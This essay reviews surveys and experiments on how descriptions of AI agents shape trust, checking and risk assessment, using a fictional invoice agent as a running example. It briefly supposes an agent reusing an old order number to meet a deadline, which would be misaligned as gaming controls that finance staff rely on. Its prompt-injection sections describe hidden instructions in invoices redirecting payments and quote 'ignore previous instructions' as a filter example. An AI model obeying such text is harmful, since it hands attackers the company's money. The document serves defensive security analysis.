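*Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey by the research company Charter of 5,002 US office workers who use AI at work. Of the 503 executives surveyed, 32.8% said they trusted AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff who manage nobody. Seniority seems to go with more trust in AI among office workers, but with more scepticism among researchers. The questions were different, but it would be rash to assume that chief executives share professors' doubts. The survey also left out people who don't use AI, who may be the most doubtful. Peck points out that it recorded whether executives say they trust AI, not whether they follow its advice in important decisions.

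A third survey, *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), concerns whether AI is worth its cost. It asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries about their firms' use of AI and its effects. Nine in ten reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only an hour and a half a week, so many probably get their idea of what a model is from other people's descriptions.

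*From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) is the study closest to a risk register. It reports 25 interviews, held between January 2025 and April 2026, with staff of security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Six of the participants were managers, including four chief information security officers. Each participant designed a workflow that used a language model, argued against the design, and then rated the likelihood and impact of five risks, such as fabricated information and leaks of sensitive data. The researchers had left prompt injection off the list, but participants kept bringing it up themselves.

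Most of these participants valued models for repetitive work such as writing reports but rejected them for core decisions such as detecting attacks. They blamed the limits less on the models than on their own organisations' lack of readiness and on colleagues who would rely on the output too much. They worried that attacks would go unnoticed as people delegated more. That worry is about how people behave, so a person can hold it whatever they think about machine understanding. The interview topics included models' strengths and weaknesses but not whether models understand.

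Developers who ranked the risks of their own agents for *The Perils of Agency* (2026) differed widely on which worried them most. An engineer in banking put poor reproducibility first and attacks on the agent's external resources fifth. An engineer working on corporate services put those attacks first. The two engineers build different products, so we can't tell from the rankings alone whether beliefs about models influenced their answers.

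### Why doubt about accuracy is a poor substitute

The share of developers who distrusted AI accuracy, 46%, would not be a reliable estimate of how many think that models understand nothing, even if the same people had answered both questions. Suppose that 100 employees of one company take a survey in which 46 distrust the accuracy of AI output and 71 deny that models are intelligent. The number who hold both views could be anywhere from 17 to 46, so anywhere from 0 to 29 of the 46 who distrust the output could think that models are intelligent.

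The two doubts also depend on different things. A developer's trust in models' accuracy may fall after a week of debugging and recover when a better model comes out. Doubt about understanding depends partly on what a person means by "understand", and Michael and colleagues let each respondent decide that. Many respondents who commented on those questions said they would have preferred a set definition.

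Neither doubt shows how someone would rate the risk of an agent. People rate that risk for a particular harm and an agent with particular permissions, and none of the questions about trust or intelligence includes either. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), only 20% of those who develop with AI use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot systems in production. That might reflect fear of what an agent could break, but it might equally reflect company rules or the fact that many developers never run production systems.

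The 2022 survey comes closest to comparing beliefs about understanding with beliefs about risk. Michael and colleagues asked whether decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Overall, 36% of respondents agreed, as did 46% of women. The survey also found that 37% of women thought a text-only model could understand language, compared with 58% of men. Women as a group were thus more doubtful about understanding and more worried about catastrophe, the opposite of what one would expect from the main hypothesis.

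This comparison is weak evidence. It concerns groups, so the women who doubted understanding may not be the ones who feared catastrophe. A nuclear-scale disaster is also very different from a misdirected payment. Michael and colleagues suggest that the worry stems instead from the disproportionate harm technology has already done to women and minorities.

Some respondents objected to the catastrophe question. They argued that AI systems have no agency to make decisions, and that people's choices about training data, design and deployment are behind everything these systems do. A risk manager who reasons this way might drop the agent from the risk register or enter the same risk under the name of whoever deployed it. A survey could find out which by describing an invoice agent and its permissions, then asking the same people whether it understands invoices, how often it makes mistakes and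 how likely it is to pay a fraudster within a year.

### How opinion may have moved in 2026

The survey by Højer and colleagues closed in January 2025, before the agents that companies now use existed. When asked about future systems based on similar technology, about 60% of respondents still denied that these would be intelligent, but the share who disagreed strongly fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the sceptics were evidently open to changing their minds, though it is not known whether they have.

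The share of developers with a favourable view of AI tools fell from 77% in 2023 to 72% in 2024 and 60% in 2025, then rose to 62% in 2026. The small rise may not reflect a real change in opinion. Respondents choose to take part and hear of the survey mainly through Stack Overflow's website, blog and email list, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). In 2026 the survey also stopped asking people whether they were developers by profession.

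Daily users are more favourable, at 71%, but people who like a tool also use it more. Greater use does not reliably bring greater trust. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that use was rising while trust fell. The spread of agents in large companies is also a poor measure of belief, because a company can scale up agents whether or not its managers think agents understand their work. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a McKinsey survey published in August 2026, found that 40% of respondents from large organisations were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier.

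Better agents will probably weaken doubts about accuracy faster than doubts about understanding. Bender and Koller's argument depends on what a model learns from, so falling error rates give people convinced by the octopus story little reason to change their minds. If doubts about accuracy do fade faster, more practitioners will come to think that an agent is accurate but understands nothing. They may see little need to check the agent's work, and may not expect it to look for a way around a blocked payment.

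## Experiments on how descriptions of AI change trust and checking

Experiments can test whether a belief about language models makes people careless by giving randomly assigned groups different descriptions of the same system. Apart from chance, the groups differ only in what they read or watched, so a later difference in trust or checking comes from the description. Surveys cannot show whether the belief is the cause. A manager who calls an agent "autocomplete" may skip checks for an unrelated reason, or may have picked up the word in a department that was already careless.

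Most of the experiments on AI recorded the opinions of members of the public. Two recruited managers, and one of those also counted the errors the managers missed.

### Machines, tools and companions

Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, came closest to testing a deflationary claim. They made three videos about language models, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator and the same account of how models learn from data. One presented the models as machines and explained how they generate text, one presented them as tools and covered the tasks they suit, and one presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own. The three videos follow Dennett's physical, design and intentional stances, respectively. A fourth group watched no video.

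In November 2024, 470 US adults without specialist knowledge of AI rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how far language models possess 40 mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things. People who had watched the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. They gave higher ratings for cognitive capacities (5.00 against 4.47) and emotional ones (2.15 against 1.62), but not for bodily ones. The difference remained when the researchers excluded the five capacities mentioned in the video.

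The machine video, which taught viewers that a model is an engineered system that generates text by a mechanism, did not lower these ratings below those of the group that watched nothing. Ratings of emotional capacities had little room to fall, since most people already put them near the bottom of the scale. Ratings of cognitive capacities, such as reasoning and knowing things, were in the middle of the scale, but they were also about the same in both groups.

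The videos did change how viewers felt. Machine viewers felt more positive about language models than people who saw no video (4.98 against 4.48) and more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted (5.15 against 4.70). Tool viewers were the most confident, and they trusted the output of models more than companion viewers did (4.77 against 4.31). The companion video gave the most human-like description of models and produced the least trust in their output. This differs from what critics of anthropomorphic language, which describes a system as if it were a person, often warn, namely that such language makes people trust the system too much.

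A manager who feels at ease with an agent because it is only a machine would fit the main hypothesis, but that manager might still check the agent's work. Chen and colleagues measured something closer to checking in a second experiment. In August 2025 they showed the same videos to a new sample of 604 people, again with a group that saw none, and asked everyone eight difficult factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether it is possible to scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal. Each question came with a reply from a fictitious model called Theta. Half of the replies were wrong, and half contradicted themselves, for instance by stating that divers can visit the ruins and then that diving there is banned.

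The videos made no detectable difference to overall reliance. Participants gave the same answer as Theta about 75% of the time, and all four groups fell between 74% and 77%. But machine viewers agreed with self-contradictory replies 57% of the time, compared with 62% across all groups, which implies about 64% for the other three. On consistent replies, machine viewers agreed with Theta 87% of the time, slightly more than the overall 85%. They had become a little better at reacting to a visible fault, as the rival hypothesis would predict, without becoming suspicious of everything.

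With that kind of vigilance, people could notice a contradiction on the page but not a plain falsehood. The researchers had picked questions outside common knowledge, and participants agreed with Theta 80% of the time when it was wrong and 71% when it was right, a difference that could be chance. Similarly, a clerk who reads invoices more suspiciously, but doesn't call the supplier, will still approve a fraudulent one that adds up.

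Using Theta also partly undid the effect of the videos. Companion viewers who had already answered the questions with Theta rated the cognitive capacities of language models at 5.41, compared with 5.83 for those who had not yet used it. For tool viewers, the ratings were 4.79 and 5.33. Theta was far less reliable than the models people use at work, so the size of the drop means little. But if a few minutes of use can partly undo the effect of a video, months of working with an agent may influence a practitioner's view of it more than the vendor's description does.

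### Changing only the words

The three videos differed in content as well as vocabulary. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, kept the content the same and changed the words. They edited published articles about language models and about recommendation systems (the software that suggests films or products) into two versions each. In one version, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while in the other, nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

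Between January and May 2026, 718 US adults who passed a reading test read seven or eight pages of this material. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers compared how much opinions changed among readers of each version.

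They reported Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

$$BF_{01}=\frac{P(\text{data}\mid\text{wording has no effect})}{P(\text{data}\mid\text{wording has an effect})}$$

A Bayes factor of 5 here means that the data are five times as probable if the wording has no effect as if it has one. A value near 1 favors neither possibility. This measure suits the question because it can provide evidence of no effect, which a nonsignificant result from an ordinary significance test cannot.

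With both technologies pooled, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on only seven, weakly favoured an effect on one (whether AI will match human teachers), and was inconclusive on five. Those five included loss of control and the responsibility that people assigned to the AI system itself, which are two of the measures closest to what a risk manager has to judge. The experiment therefore does not prove that wording makes no difference to those two measures for language models.

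To check that a single sitting could change people's minds, Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic dangers from AI, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a clearly worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor above 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor about 37). The second result is less certain because the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and this analysis had no comparison group, so some of the fall could come from the questions. Even these warnings produced no clear change in views about losing control, and the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility people assigned to users and developers.

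The information a text gives about danger therefore seems to matter more than whether it uses "thinks" or "processes". General information about AI may have very little effect, though. In *The Influence of Framing, Domain and Task Type on Trust in AI* (Guidi, Reina and colleagues, 2025), 280 Italians each read one of three texts: a history of AI, an account of its technical abilities or a recipe for tiramisu. They then rated six imaginary AI systems. Readers of either AI text trusted these systems no more than readers of the recipe did. The system's purpose mattered much more. Participants trusted insurance systems most, then medical ones, then those for personal relationships. They also trusted systems that recommend things more than systems that generate them. The technical text was the hardest to understand, scoring 3.2 out of 5 against 4.6 for the recipe, so the experiment is a poor test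 of what a clear technical explanation would do.

Wording may matter more to people who know little about AI. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), a University of South Carolina study, used a story about a medical chatbot whose advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version, the chatbot "made an error" and recommended a dangerous cure. In the other, a recommendation "was generated by" it. The 122 students in the final sample assigned the chatbot almost the same average responsibility in both versions, 49.9 and 49.1 out of 100. Students with little experience of AI blamed the chatbot more when the story described it as acting, but more experienced students did not.

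The South Carolina researchers also report that the active wording reduced the blame placed on the company. That finding depends on their statistical model, as the raw averages go slightly the other way: the company's average blame score was 72 with the active wording and 69 with the other. Half of the students rated their own experience of AI at 10 out of 100 or less, so the "more experienced" students may still have had little experience.

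Two robot studies show a similar pattern. Factory workers saw a robot as more human-like after reading a description in which it was called "Paul" and waited patiently while employees had lunch. A later study with technology students did not reproduce the effect. If experience does protect people from the influence of wording, most practitioners should be harder to influence than the public, but the experiment with managers complicates that prediction.

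### Calling an agent an employee

Some companies now give AI agents names, job descriptions and a place on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance for *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, and 23% said their company lists AI agents on its chart. Three of the four researchers work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group.

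About a week later, 857 of the managers returned for an experiment, and 813 passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents, which were job descriptions for the human resources managers and budgets for the finance managers. The researchers had put errors in all of them. A third of the managers read that they had drafted the documents with an AI tool. Another third read that the drafts came from "ALEX-3", an AI employee who reported to them and appeared on the department's chart. The rest read that the drafts came from Alex, a recently hired human. The documents themselves were the same across the three groups.

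The main measure of checking was an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a manager's flags that marked real errors) and recall (the share of real errors that the manager found).

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

A manager who flags ten passages in documents with 20 errors, and is right about seven, has a precision of 0.70, a recall of 0.35 and an F1 of 0.47. Only the 713 managers who submitted their reviewed documents have a score.

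Across the whole sample, calling the author an AI employee instead of an AI tool had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. Wiles and colleagues found differences when they looked separately at managers whose companies already had agents on a chart.

| Outcome | All managers, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" | Agents already on chart, "AI tool" | Change with "AI employee" |
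|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | −0.004 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Share of errors found | 41% | −0.4 points | 37% | −7 points |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 46% | +3 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility assigned to themselves | 59% | −2 points | 51% | −9 points |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 14% | +3 points | 19% | +8 points |

In that subgroup, the employee label lowered the F1 score by 16% and raised requests for another review by 44%. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Wiles explained the mechanism with a spreadsheet analogy. Someone who makes a mistake in a spreadsheet thinks "I made a mistake", but someone who calls the spreadsheet Steve may start to think that Steve made it.

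Managers who thought that Alex was a person checked about as well as those who thought they had used a tool, so the word "employee" cannot explain the result by itself. Wiles and colleagues suggest that managers neither take responsibility for an AI employee's work, as they would with a tool, nor supervise it as they would a person.

It is less clear that the employee label made the work riskier. With the label, managers found fewer errors but asked for help more often, which was usually sensible. They earned a bonus for requesting a review if they had found less than half of the errors and lost money if they had found most of them, and the average manager found well under half. In this subgroup, the label raised the share of managers who made the right choice about review, given their own results, by about 17 percentage points.

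A rough calculation shows how much depends on the second reviewer. Suppose that this person finds 37% of the errors, independently of the first, and that managers ask for help equally often whether they have missed many errors or few. Using the subgroup's figures, the share of errors that survives is

$$\text{tool: } 0.63\times(0.50+0.50\times0.63)\approx0.51$$

$$\text{employee: } 0.70\times(0.28+0.72\times0.63)\approx0.51$$

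The extra reviews make up almost exactly for the weaker first check, but they take more staff time. If the second reviewer is also told that an AI employee wrote the document and finds only 30%, about 55% of the errors remain. Even more remain if both reviewers overlook the same things, or if there is no second reviewer, as in many offices. Wiles and colleagues recorded requests for review, not what a second reviewer would have caught, so their data don't show which case is realistic.

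Wiles and colleagues also asked managers how much authority an AI system should have, from none to full autonomy. Of all the questions in these experiments, this is the closest to a decision about an agent's permissions. In companies with no agents on their organization chart, 41% of managers who saw the tool label would let the system make at least some decisions without a human. The share was about 6 points higher with the employee label, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3 points to a rise of nearly 15. The label also showed no effect on whether managers would hire more staff or invest the same money in the AI system. Nearly nine in ten chose the AI system, whatever they had read.

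Of the two AI labels, "tool" attributes less to the system. Among the managers whose behaviour changed, it was associated with more careful checking and a stronger sense of personal responsibility, which fits poorly with the main hypothesis. But a manager can call an agent a tool without having a view on whether it understands budgets. The text about the tool described it as a generative AI system that uses "natural language processing", and no group read that the system understood nothing.

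### How far to trust the subgroup

Researchers who divide a sample in enough ways will eventually find a group in which something happened. If a treatment does nothing and a team tests ten unrelated subgroups at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx0.40$$

Wiles and colleagues had a reason for choosing this subgroup, since "AI employee" may sound like a joke in a company that has none. They also checked whether heavy AI use, industry or company size could produce the same pattern, and none did. In their tables, they test whether the effect of the employee label differed by organisation chart for 24 outcomes. Four of these passed the 5% threshold, compared with about one expected by chance. However, the four overlap, because recall is part of the F1 score and the measure of whether a request was sensible depends on who made one.

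The evidence for the shift in responsibility, which has attracted much of the attention, is weaker. The label's effect on responsibility differs between managers with and without agents on their charts, but only at the looser 10% threshold for statistical significance.

The group is also small. If 23% of the 713 managers with a score had agents on their charts, each label went to about 55 of them. The employee label lowered F1 scores by 0.084 more in companies with agents on a chart than in companies without. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.16, so the true difference could be close to zero or about twice the estimate.

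The team registered the experiment, but the public entry does not show whether the team chose its subgroup before seeing the data. The entry, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), lists the three labels, the outcomes and an expected sample of about 790, close to the 813 the team got. It does not mention organisation charts. The detailed analysis plan, which is not public, may well have included the subgroup.

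Even a solid subgroup result would not show that adding an agent to a company's chart makes managers sensitive to the label. The experiment randomly assigned the label each manager saw, but not whether their company put agents on its chart. Companies that do so are larger and more often in technology, and their managers are more enthusiastic about AI. Testing whether the chart itself has an effect would require persuading companies to add agents at random, or at least following the same managers before and after the change.

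Other accounts of the finding often omit these qualifications. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) gives the drop as 18% fewer errors in a study of more than 1,200 managers, without mentioning the subgroup. Fortune (2026), paraphrasing Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, describes employees who worked with human-like AI tools as becoming lazier. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article for the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, does report that the overall differences were too small to be significant. A security manager who had read only the BCG and Fortune articles would expect the label to weaken checking in any company, although the experiment found no such effect in most of them.

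The figures above come from a draft of March 2026. Wiles's public research page, *Works in Progress*, gives the same main results, and HCAMag reports that a version published in July with a new subtitle kept the 16% figure. Both describe the same managers, so neither is a replication. A new experiment could recruit only from companies that have agents on their organization charts, announce the comparison beforehand and include several hundred people under each label.

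### What raised managers' sense of risk

Only one of the experiments on managers measured perceived risk itself. In *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI*, Merritt, Dominski and colleagues (2025) showed each of about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain one of three videos about two minutes long. The first summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, the second summarised evidence that it displaces workers, and the third gave neutral facts about AI companies. Most of the managers already liked AI, and around three quarters said their teams used it every week.

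The video about lost jobs lowered managers' intention to adopt or advocate AI by 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations. About two thirds of those who saw it scored below the neutral group's average, compared with the half expected if the video had no effect. Merritt and colleagues attribute the fall about equally to managers seeing fewer benefits and seeing more risks. This split is less certain than the fall itself because it comes from a statistical analysis of beliefs that the researchers did not vary at random. The productivity video had no significant effect on average, probably because the managers were already familiar with its message.

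A two-minute video can change how risky AI looks to managers, at least immediately afterwards. But the video did this by describing consequences, and the risks concerned jobs and disruption at work rather than an agent paying a fraudster. The managers leaned towards avoiding the risk by using less AI, and the published outcomes do not include whether they would have paid for approvals or monitoring instead. A company that sees more risk could buy fewer agents or restrict the ones it has, but only restricting them would increase its safeguards budget.

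### Two minutes of video and ten years of office talk

A short experiment can miss an effect that builds up over time. An employee may hear "it's just predicting the next word" for years, in training, from colleagues and from the head of security. This is more like the name of a driver-assistance system, which a driver sees for as long as they own the car, than like a single video. Each repetition could add a small shift, or repetition could do nothing after the first few times. In the second case, long exposure would make the effect last longer but not make it larger.

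Hou and colleagues' experiment would probably have missed the effect of the wording if it moved opinions by only 0.1 standard deviations. The experiment had 366 people in the anthropomorphic groups and 352 in the others. By a conventional calculation, samples of that size have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations. For language models alone, with 175 and 162 people, that difference rises to about 0.31.

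A small shift in a manager's estimate of likelihood can change a budget, but only if it crosses the threshold at which safeguards become worth buying. For the fictional invoice agent, that threshold is about 7.7%. A manager whose estimate drops from 8% to 7.5% turns the safeguards down, while one whose estimate drops from 20% to 19% still buys them all. We therefore can't infer much about spending from the average effect on opinion without also knowing how many companies are near that threshold, which nobody has measured.

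Another problem is that the comparison groups had already heard plenty about language models. They watched no video, but by 2024 or 2025 many must have come across the idea that these models only predict text. An experiment measures only the effect of hearing the idea once more. If the idea had already changed most people's views, the machine video would add little, even though the idea's total effect was large. The productivity video that did not sway managers may be an example of this.

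Studies of the public are also a doubtful guide to how practitioners respond, and they could overstate or understate the effect of wording. Practitioners know more about AI, and in the South Carolina experiment people who knew more responded less to wording. But practitioners also work in organisations that can put a description into practice. "AI employee" seems to have meant more to managers who had seen one on an organisation chart, and "only a tool" may mean more in a company whose rules treat agents like any other software. Volunteers on a survey website have no such rules to follow and no work at stake.

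Researchers can run longer experiments in real workplaces. In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) gave 388 employees of a large US retailer the same AI tool and varied only the structure around its use. One of their two interventions was "cognitive reframing". They studied productivity and document quality, but a company could use the same approach to vary how its training material describes an agent, then compare what each group lets the agent do six months later.

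So far, nearly all the evidence concerns how a description of AI changes what people believe. The work with Theta and ALEX-3 also covers whether people check, but not how they rate the risk beforehand. The Dr. A.I. story concerns how people explain an incident afterward. Merritt and colleagues measured perceived risk and intentions, though not in response to a claim about what AI is. None of these researchers asked anyone to fill in a risk register or set a budget for safeguards.

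Such a test would not be hard to run. A few hundred risk managers could each receive the invoice agent's entry with the likelihood left blank. Half of the entries would include a statement that the agent only predicts text and understands nothing. The managers would then estimate the likelihood and decide whether to spend the $30,000.

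## How the same doubt leads to looser or stricter safeguards

The way an AI agent is described could change its entry in a company's risk register. Several writers on AI security start from the claim that a language model only predicts text and conclude that companies should trust agents with very little. The opposite conclusion, that a company's usual software controls are enough, rarely appears in print.

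### Three assessments of one invoice agent

To assess a risk, a manager works out what the system is, what can go wrong, how likely that is, how much harm it would do, and which safeguards are worth adding. The manager's view of what the system is influences the other answers, because it brings to mind certain failures and their usual remedies. Three common descriptions of the fictional company's invoice agent lead to three rather different lists of risks.

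A manager who treats the agent as an ordinary software tool will compare it with the accounting package it connects to. The manager will then list outages, faulty updates and double payments as risks, and testing, patches and backups as remedies. But people who run ordinary software are used to getting the same output from the same input, and to text in an invoice field being treated as data, not as instructions. Neither is certain with an agent. The manager's list will probably omit the risk that the agent follows an instruction hidden in an invoice, and the risk that it pays an invoice on Tuesday after refusing an identical one on Monday.

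A manager who treats an invoice-processing agent as a junior employee will think of the ways clerks go wrong. Fraudsters fool clerks, and clerks cut corners under pressure, so the manager will expect forged invoices and will expect the agent to reuse an old order number to clear a bill by Friday. The manager may also worry about theft for private gain, which makes little sense for an invoice agent, and will probably overlook the risk that a vendor's overnight update changes how the agent reads dates.

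Some remedies for clerks, such as a payment limit, also apply to agents. Others depend on the worker being a person. A clerk told never to change bank details in response to an email knows that disobeying could get them fired. The same rule in an agent's prompt is one more piece of text alongside whatever the attacker wrote. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies warn that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

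A manager who treats the agent as an untrusted component, one that cannot reliably tell instructions from data, looks first at the inbox. Anyone who can send an invoice can try to give the agent instructions, so a stranger might be able to use any power the agent has. The manager therefore puts safeguards outside the model, removing the agent's power to edit bank details and having ordinary code compare each payment with the order. This manager is less likely to think of failures caused by something other than an outsider, such as an outage or the Friday deadline.

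| Does the description suggest this risk? | Ordinary software | Junior employee | Untrusted component |
|---|---|---|---|
| An outage stops a payment run halfway | Yes | No | No |
| A vendor's update changes how the agent reads invoices | Yes | No | No |
| The agent pays one invoice and refuses an identical one | No | Yes, as carelessness | Partly, if someone checks the output |
| A forged invoice arrives with no hidden instruction | No | Yes, as fraud | Partly, if code compares it with the order |
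| A hidden instruction changes a supplier's bank details | At most as a bug to fix | As a trick on a gullible clerk | Yes, as a permanent weakness |
| The agent reuses an old order number to meet a deadline | No | Yes | No |
| The agent steals for private gain | No | Yes, for no good reason | No |

The table shows what each description brings easily to mind, and a careful manager would think of more than any one column lists. The descriptions also overlap. Krebs on Security (2026), a security news site, wrote in March that agents were blurring the lines between data and code, and between "trusted co-worker and insider threat". A company could assess its agent under all three descriptions and merge the lists, which would probably take an afternoon.

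The description also affects whose record a manager uses to estimate likelihood. Suppose the company has seen no fraud through its accounting software in ten years, while its five clerks have between them paid two fraudsters in twenty years. Someone who thinks of the agent as more accounting software might put the yearly chance of fraud at 1%. Someone who thinks of it as one more clerk would get 2%, from two frauds in 100 clerk-years. But the agent now does the work of all five clerks, and the department as a whole has paid a fraudster about once every ten years, or 10% a year. A manager who thinks of an untrusted component would count attacks instead. If ten hostile invoices arrive each year and each has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

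$$1-(1-0.02)^{10}\approx 0.18$$

The company and these figures are fictional. Its $30,000 of safeguards save more than they cost if the likelihood is above about 7.7%, so a manager who estimates 1% or 2% rejects them and one who estimates 10% or 18% buys them. The comparison with a clerk can lead to either decision, depending on whether the manager counts employees or invoices.

### "It is only software"

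A manager who doubts that language models understand could favor looser safeguards by reasoning that the model only predicts text, so the agent is just software, and the company's existing software controls will cover it. The agent is software, and most companies have such controls, but they are enough only if the agent fails in the same ways as the company's other software.

Few practitioners, if any, seem to have defended this whole argument in print. TechTarget's *What seeing AI as normal technology means for IT leaders* comes close, advising readers to apply "the usual IT security controls, monitoring systems and data protections" to AI. It attributes most IT failures to poorly defined tasks or inadequate safeguards, not to rogue AI. Following this advice means applying the controls to the agent rather than assuming they already cover it, though a busy manager could take it as permission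 to do nothing new.

Large technology companies took a similar position in March 2026, when they answered NIST's request for advice on securing agents. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common view, which Amazon and Microsoft shared, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks to cover agents rather than build a separate regime. Both companies sell agents and have an interest in avoiding new rules, but by asking for additions they accepted that the existing frameworks were incomplete.

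In *Response to Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), five Princeton University researchers told NIST that existing cybersecurity frameworks deal with attackers but do not fully cover agents that fail without being attacked. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, giving each task to the same agent five times. Agents frequently produced different outcomes under identical conditions. Rewording a request without changing its meaning could change what an agent did, and most agents could not tell which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Larger models were sometimes less consistent because they had more ways to approach a task.

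The models in the Princeton tests came out between early 2024 and late 2025, so today's failure rates may be quite different. But a company can copy the method by sending its agent the same 200 invoices five times and comparing the results. How much inconsistency it can accept depends on whether anyone reviews the agent's work. The researchers note that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time may be a useful assistant but "an unacceptable autonomous system". They expect critical infrastructure to require between 99.9% and 99.999%. An agent that takes 2,000 actions a day would fail twice a day at 99.9% and about once every fifty days at 99.999%.

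The clearest evidence that practitioners mistake agents for ordinary software is in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. He has met many security professionals who assume that prompt injection is the same sort of problem as SQL injection, and he considers the comparison dangerous. SQL is the language in which programs send commands to many databases. In an SQL injection, an attacker types a command into a form on a website, and a badly written site passes it to the database, which runs it. Programmers can prevent this completely with parameterised queries, which send the command and the contents of the form separately, so that the database can never run the contents.

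A security team that makes this mistake will look for the equivalent remedy, perhaps a product that filters incoming text, and then mark the risk as closed. In the fictional register, the team would record a remaining likelihood of zero instead of 4%. David C warns against products sold as able to stop prompt injection, and wants the people who own the risk to know that some of it will remain. Doubts about understanding may play no part in the mistake, since thirty years of experience with SQL injection could be enough to cause it. David C also reports an impression from conversations and gives no count.

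A third explanation for a missing entry is that nobody knows the agent exists. Keren Katz, who works for the security company Tenable and helped to lead OWASP's work on agents, said that companies face attacks on agents "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments" (OWASP, 2025). OWASP is a non-profit body known for its lists of software risks. The lack of published arguments for looser controls is easy to overinterpret, because people who write about the security of agents mostly want more of it, and a manager who leaves an agent off the register has no reason to write about it.

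### From the same premise to stricter limits

David C argues for strict limits on the grounds that a model does not understand text as a person does, but is "simply predicting the most likely next token from the text so far". Programmers can enforce a separation between commands and data in a database, but not in a model, which receives both as tokens. Developers can label outside text as data, or train the model to give priority to its instructions, but these measures only make a successful attack less likely. A filter that looks for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" is a poor defence, since an attacker can reword the phrase endlessly.

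David C would therefore treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone without authority tricks it into using its authority for them. For an agent with tools, David C recommends assuming that a successful attack is as bad as giving the attacker those tools directly. A manager can then fill in the impact field without having an opinion about the model. If the invoice agent can edit bank details and release payments of any size, the impact is the full balance of the bank account, which may be far more than the $400,000 in the register.

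A rule that David C takes from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista is stricter still: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If $A$ is the set of permissions that the task requires, and $P_1$ to $P_n$ are the permissions that the company would give to each party whose text the model has read, then

$$\text{allowed}=A\cap P_1\cap P_2\cap\dots\cap P_n$$

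A stranger who emails an invoice can ask for money but has no authority to release it, so an agent that has read the email should not be able to release money either. The fictional company's design breaks this rule even with all the safeguards in its register, because the agent can still pay out $50,000 a day. The company could instead have the model copy the supplier's name, the order number and the amount into fixed fields. An ordinary program would compare these with the order and pay only the account already on file. A hidden instruction could still make the model enter the wrong amount, and a real supplier might be overpaid, but the money could not go to a new account.

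This argument depends less on the premise about understanding than it seems to. Clerks understand invoices and still pay fraudulent ones, because they too have to judge which messages to obey. Agents are vulnerable because nothing outside the model's own processing separates instructions from data. Better understanding might make attacks succeed less often, but it would not create that separation. So someone who believes that models understand text also has reason to accept most of David C's limits.

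Veracode, which sells tools for finding security flaws in software, has a commercial interest in similar advice. Its chief technology officer argues in TechRadar's *AI models can't fully understand security* that models "can't comprehend cybersecurity" and that developers should treat every suggestion as untrusted until someone has proved it secure. The article cites Veracode's finding that models choose secure code only 55% of the time. That figure would justify checking the code whatever the cause. The claim about comprehension adds a much less certain prediction, that models will never become reliable enough to go unchecked. A customer who accepts that prediction will expect to pay for checking tools indefinitely.

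*Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) applies the "stochastic parrots" view to agents. Salvaggio, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, describes an agentic system as a "stochastic flock", in which many language models act on one another's output. Salvaggio argues that because such a system writes code without thinking, nobody can reliably document the reasoning behind the code, so people must distrust it until they have verified it. In one example, a small town uses AI-written software to schedule rubbish collection, then finds that the software has been saving residents' requests to a file that it deletes every night.

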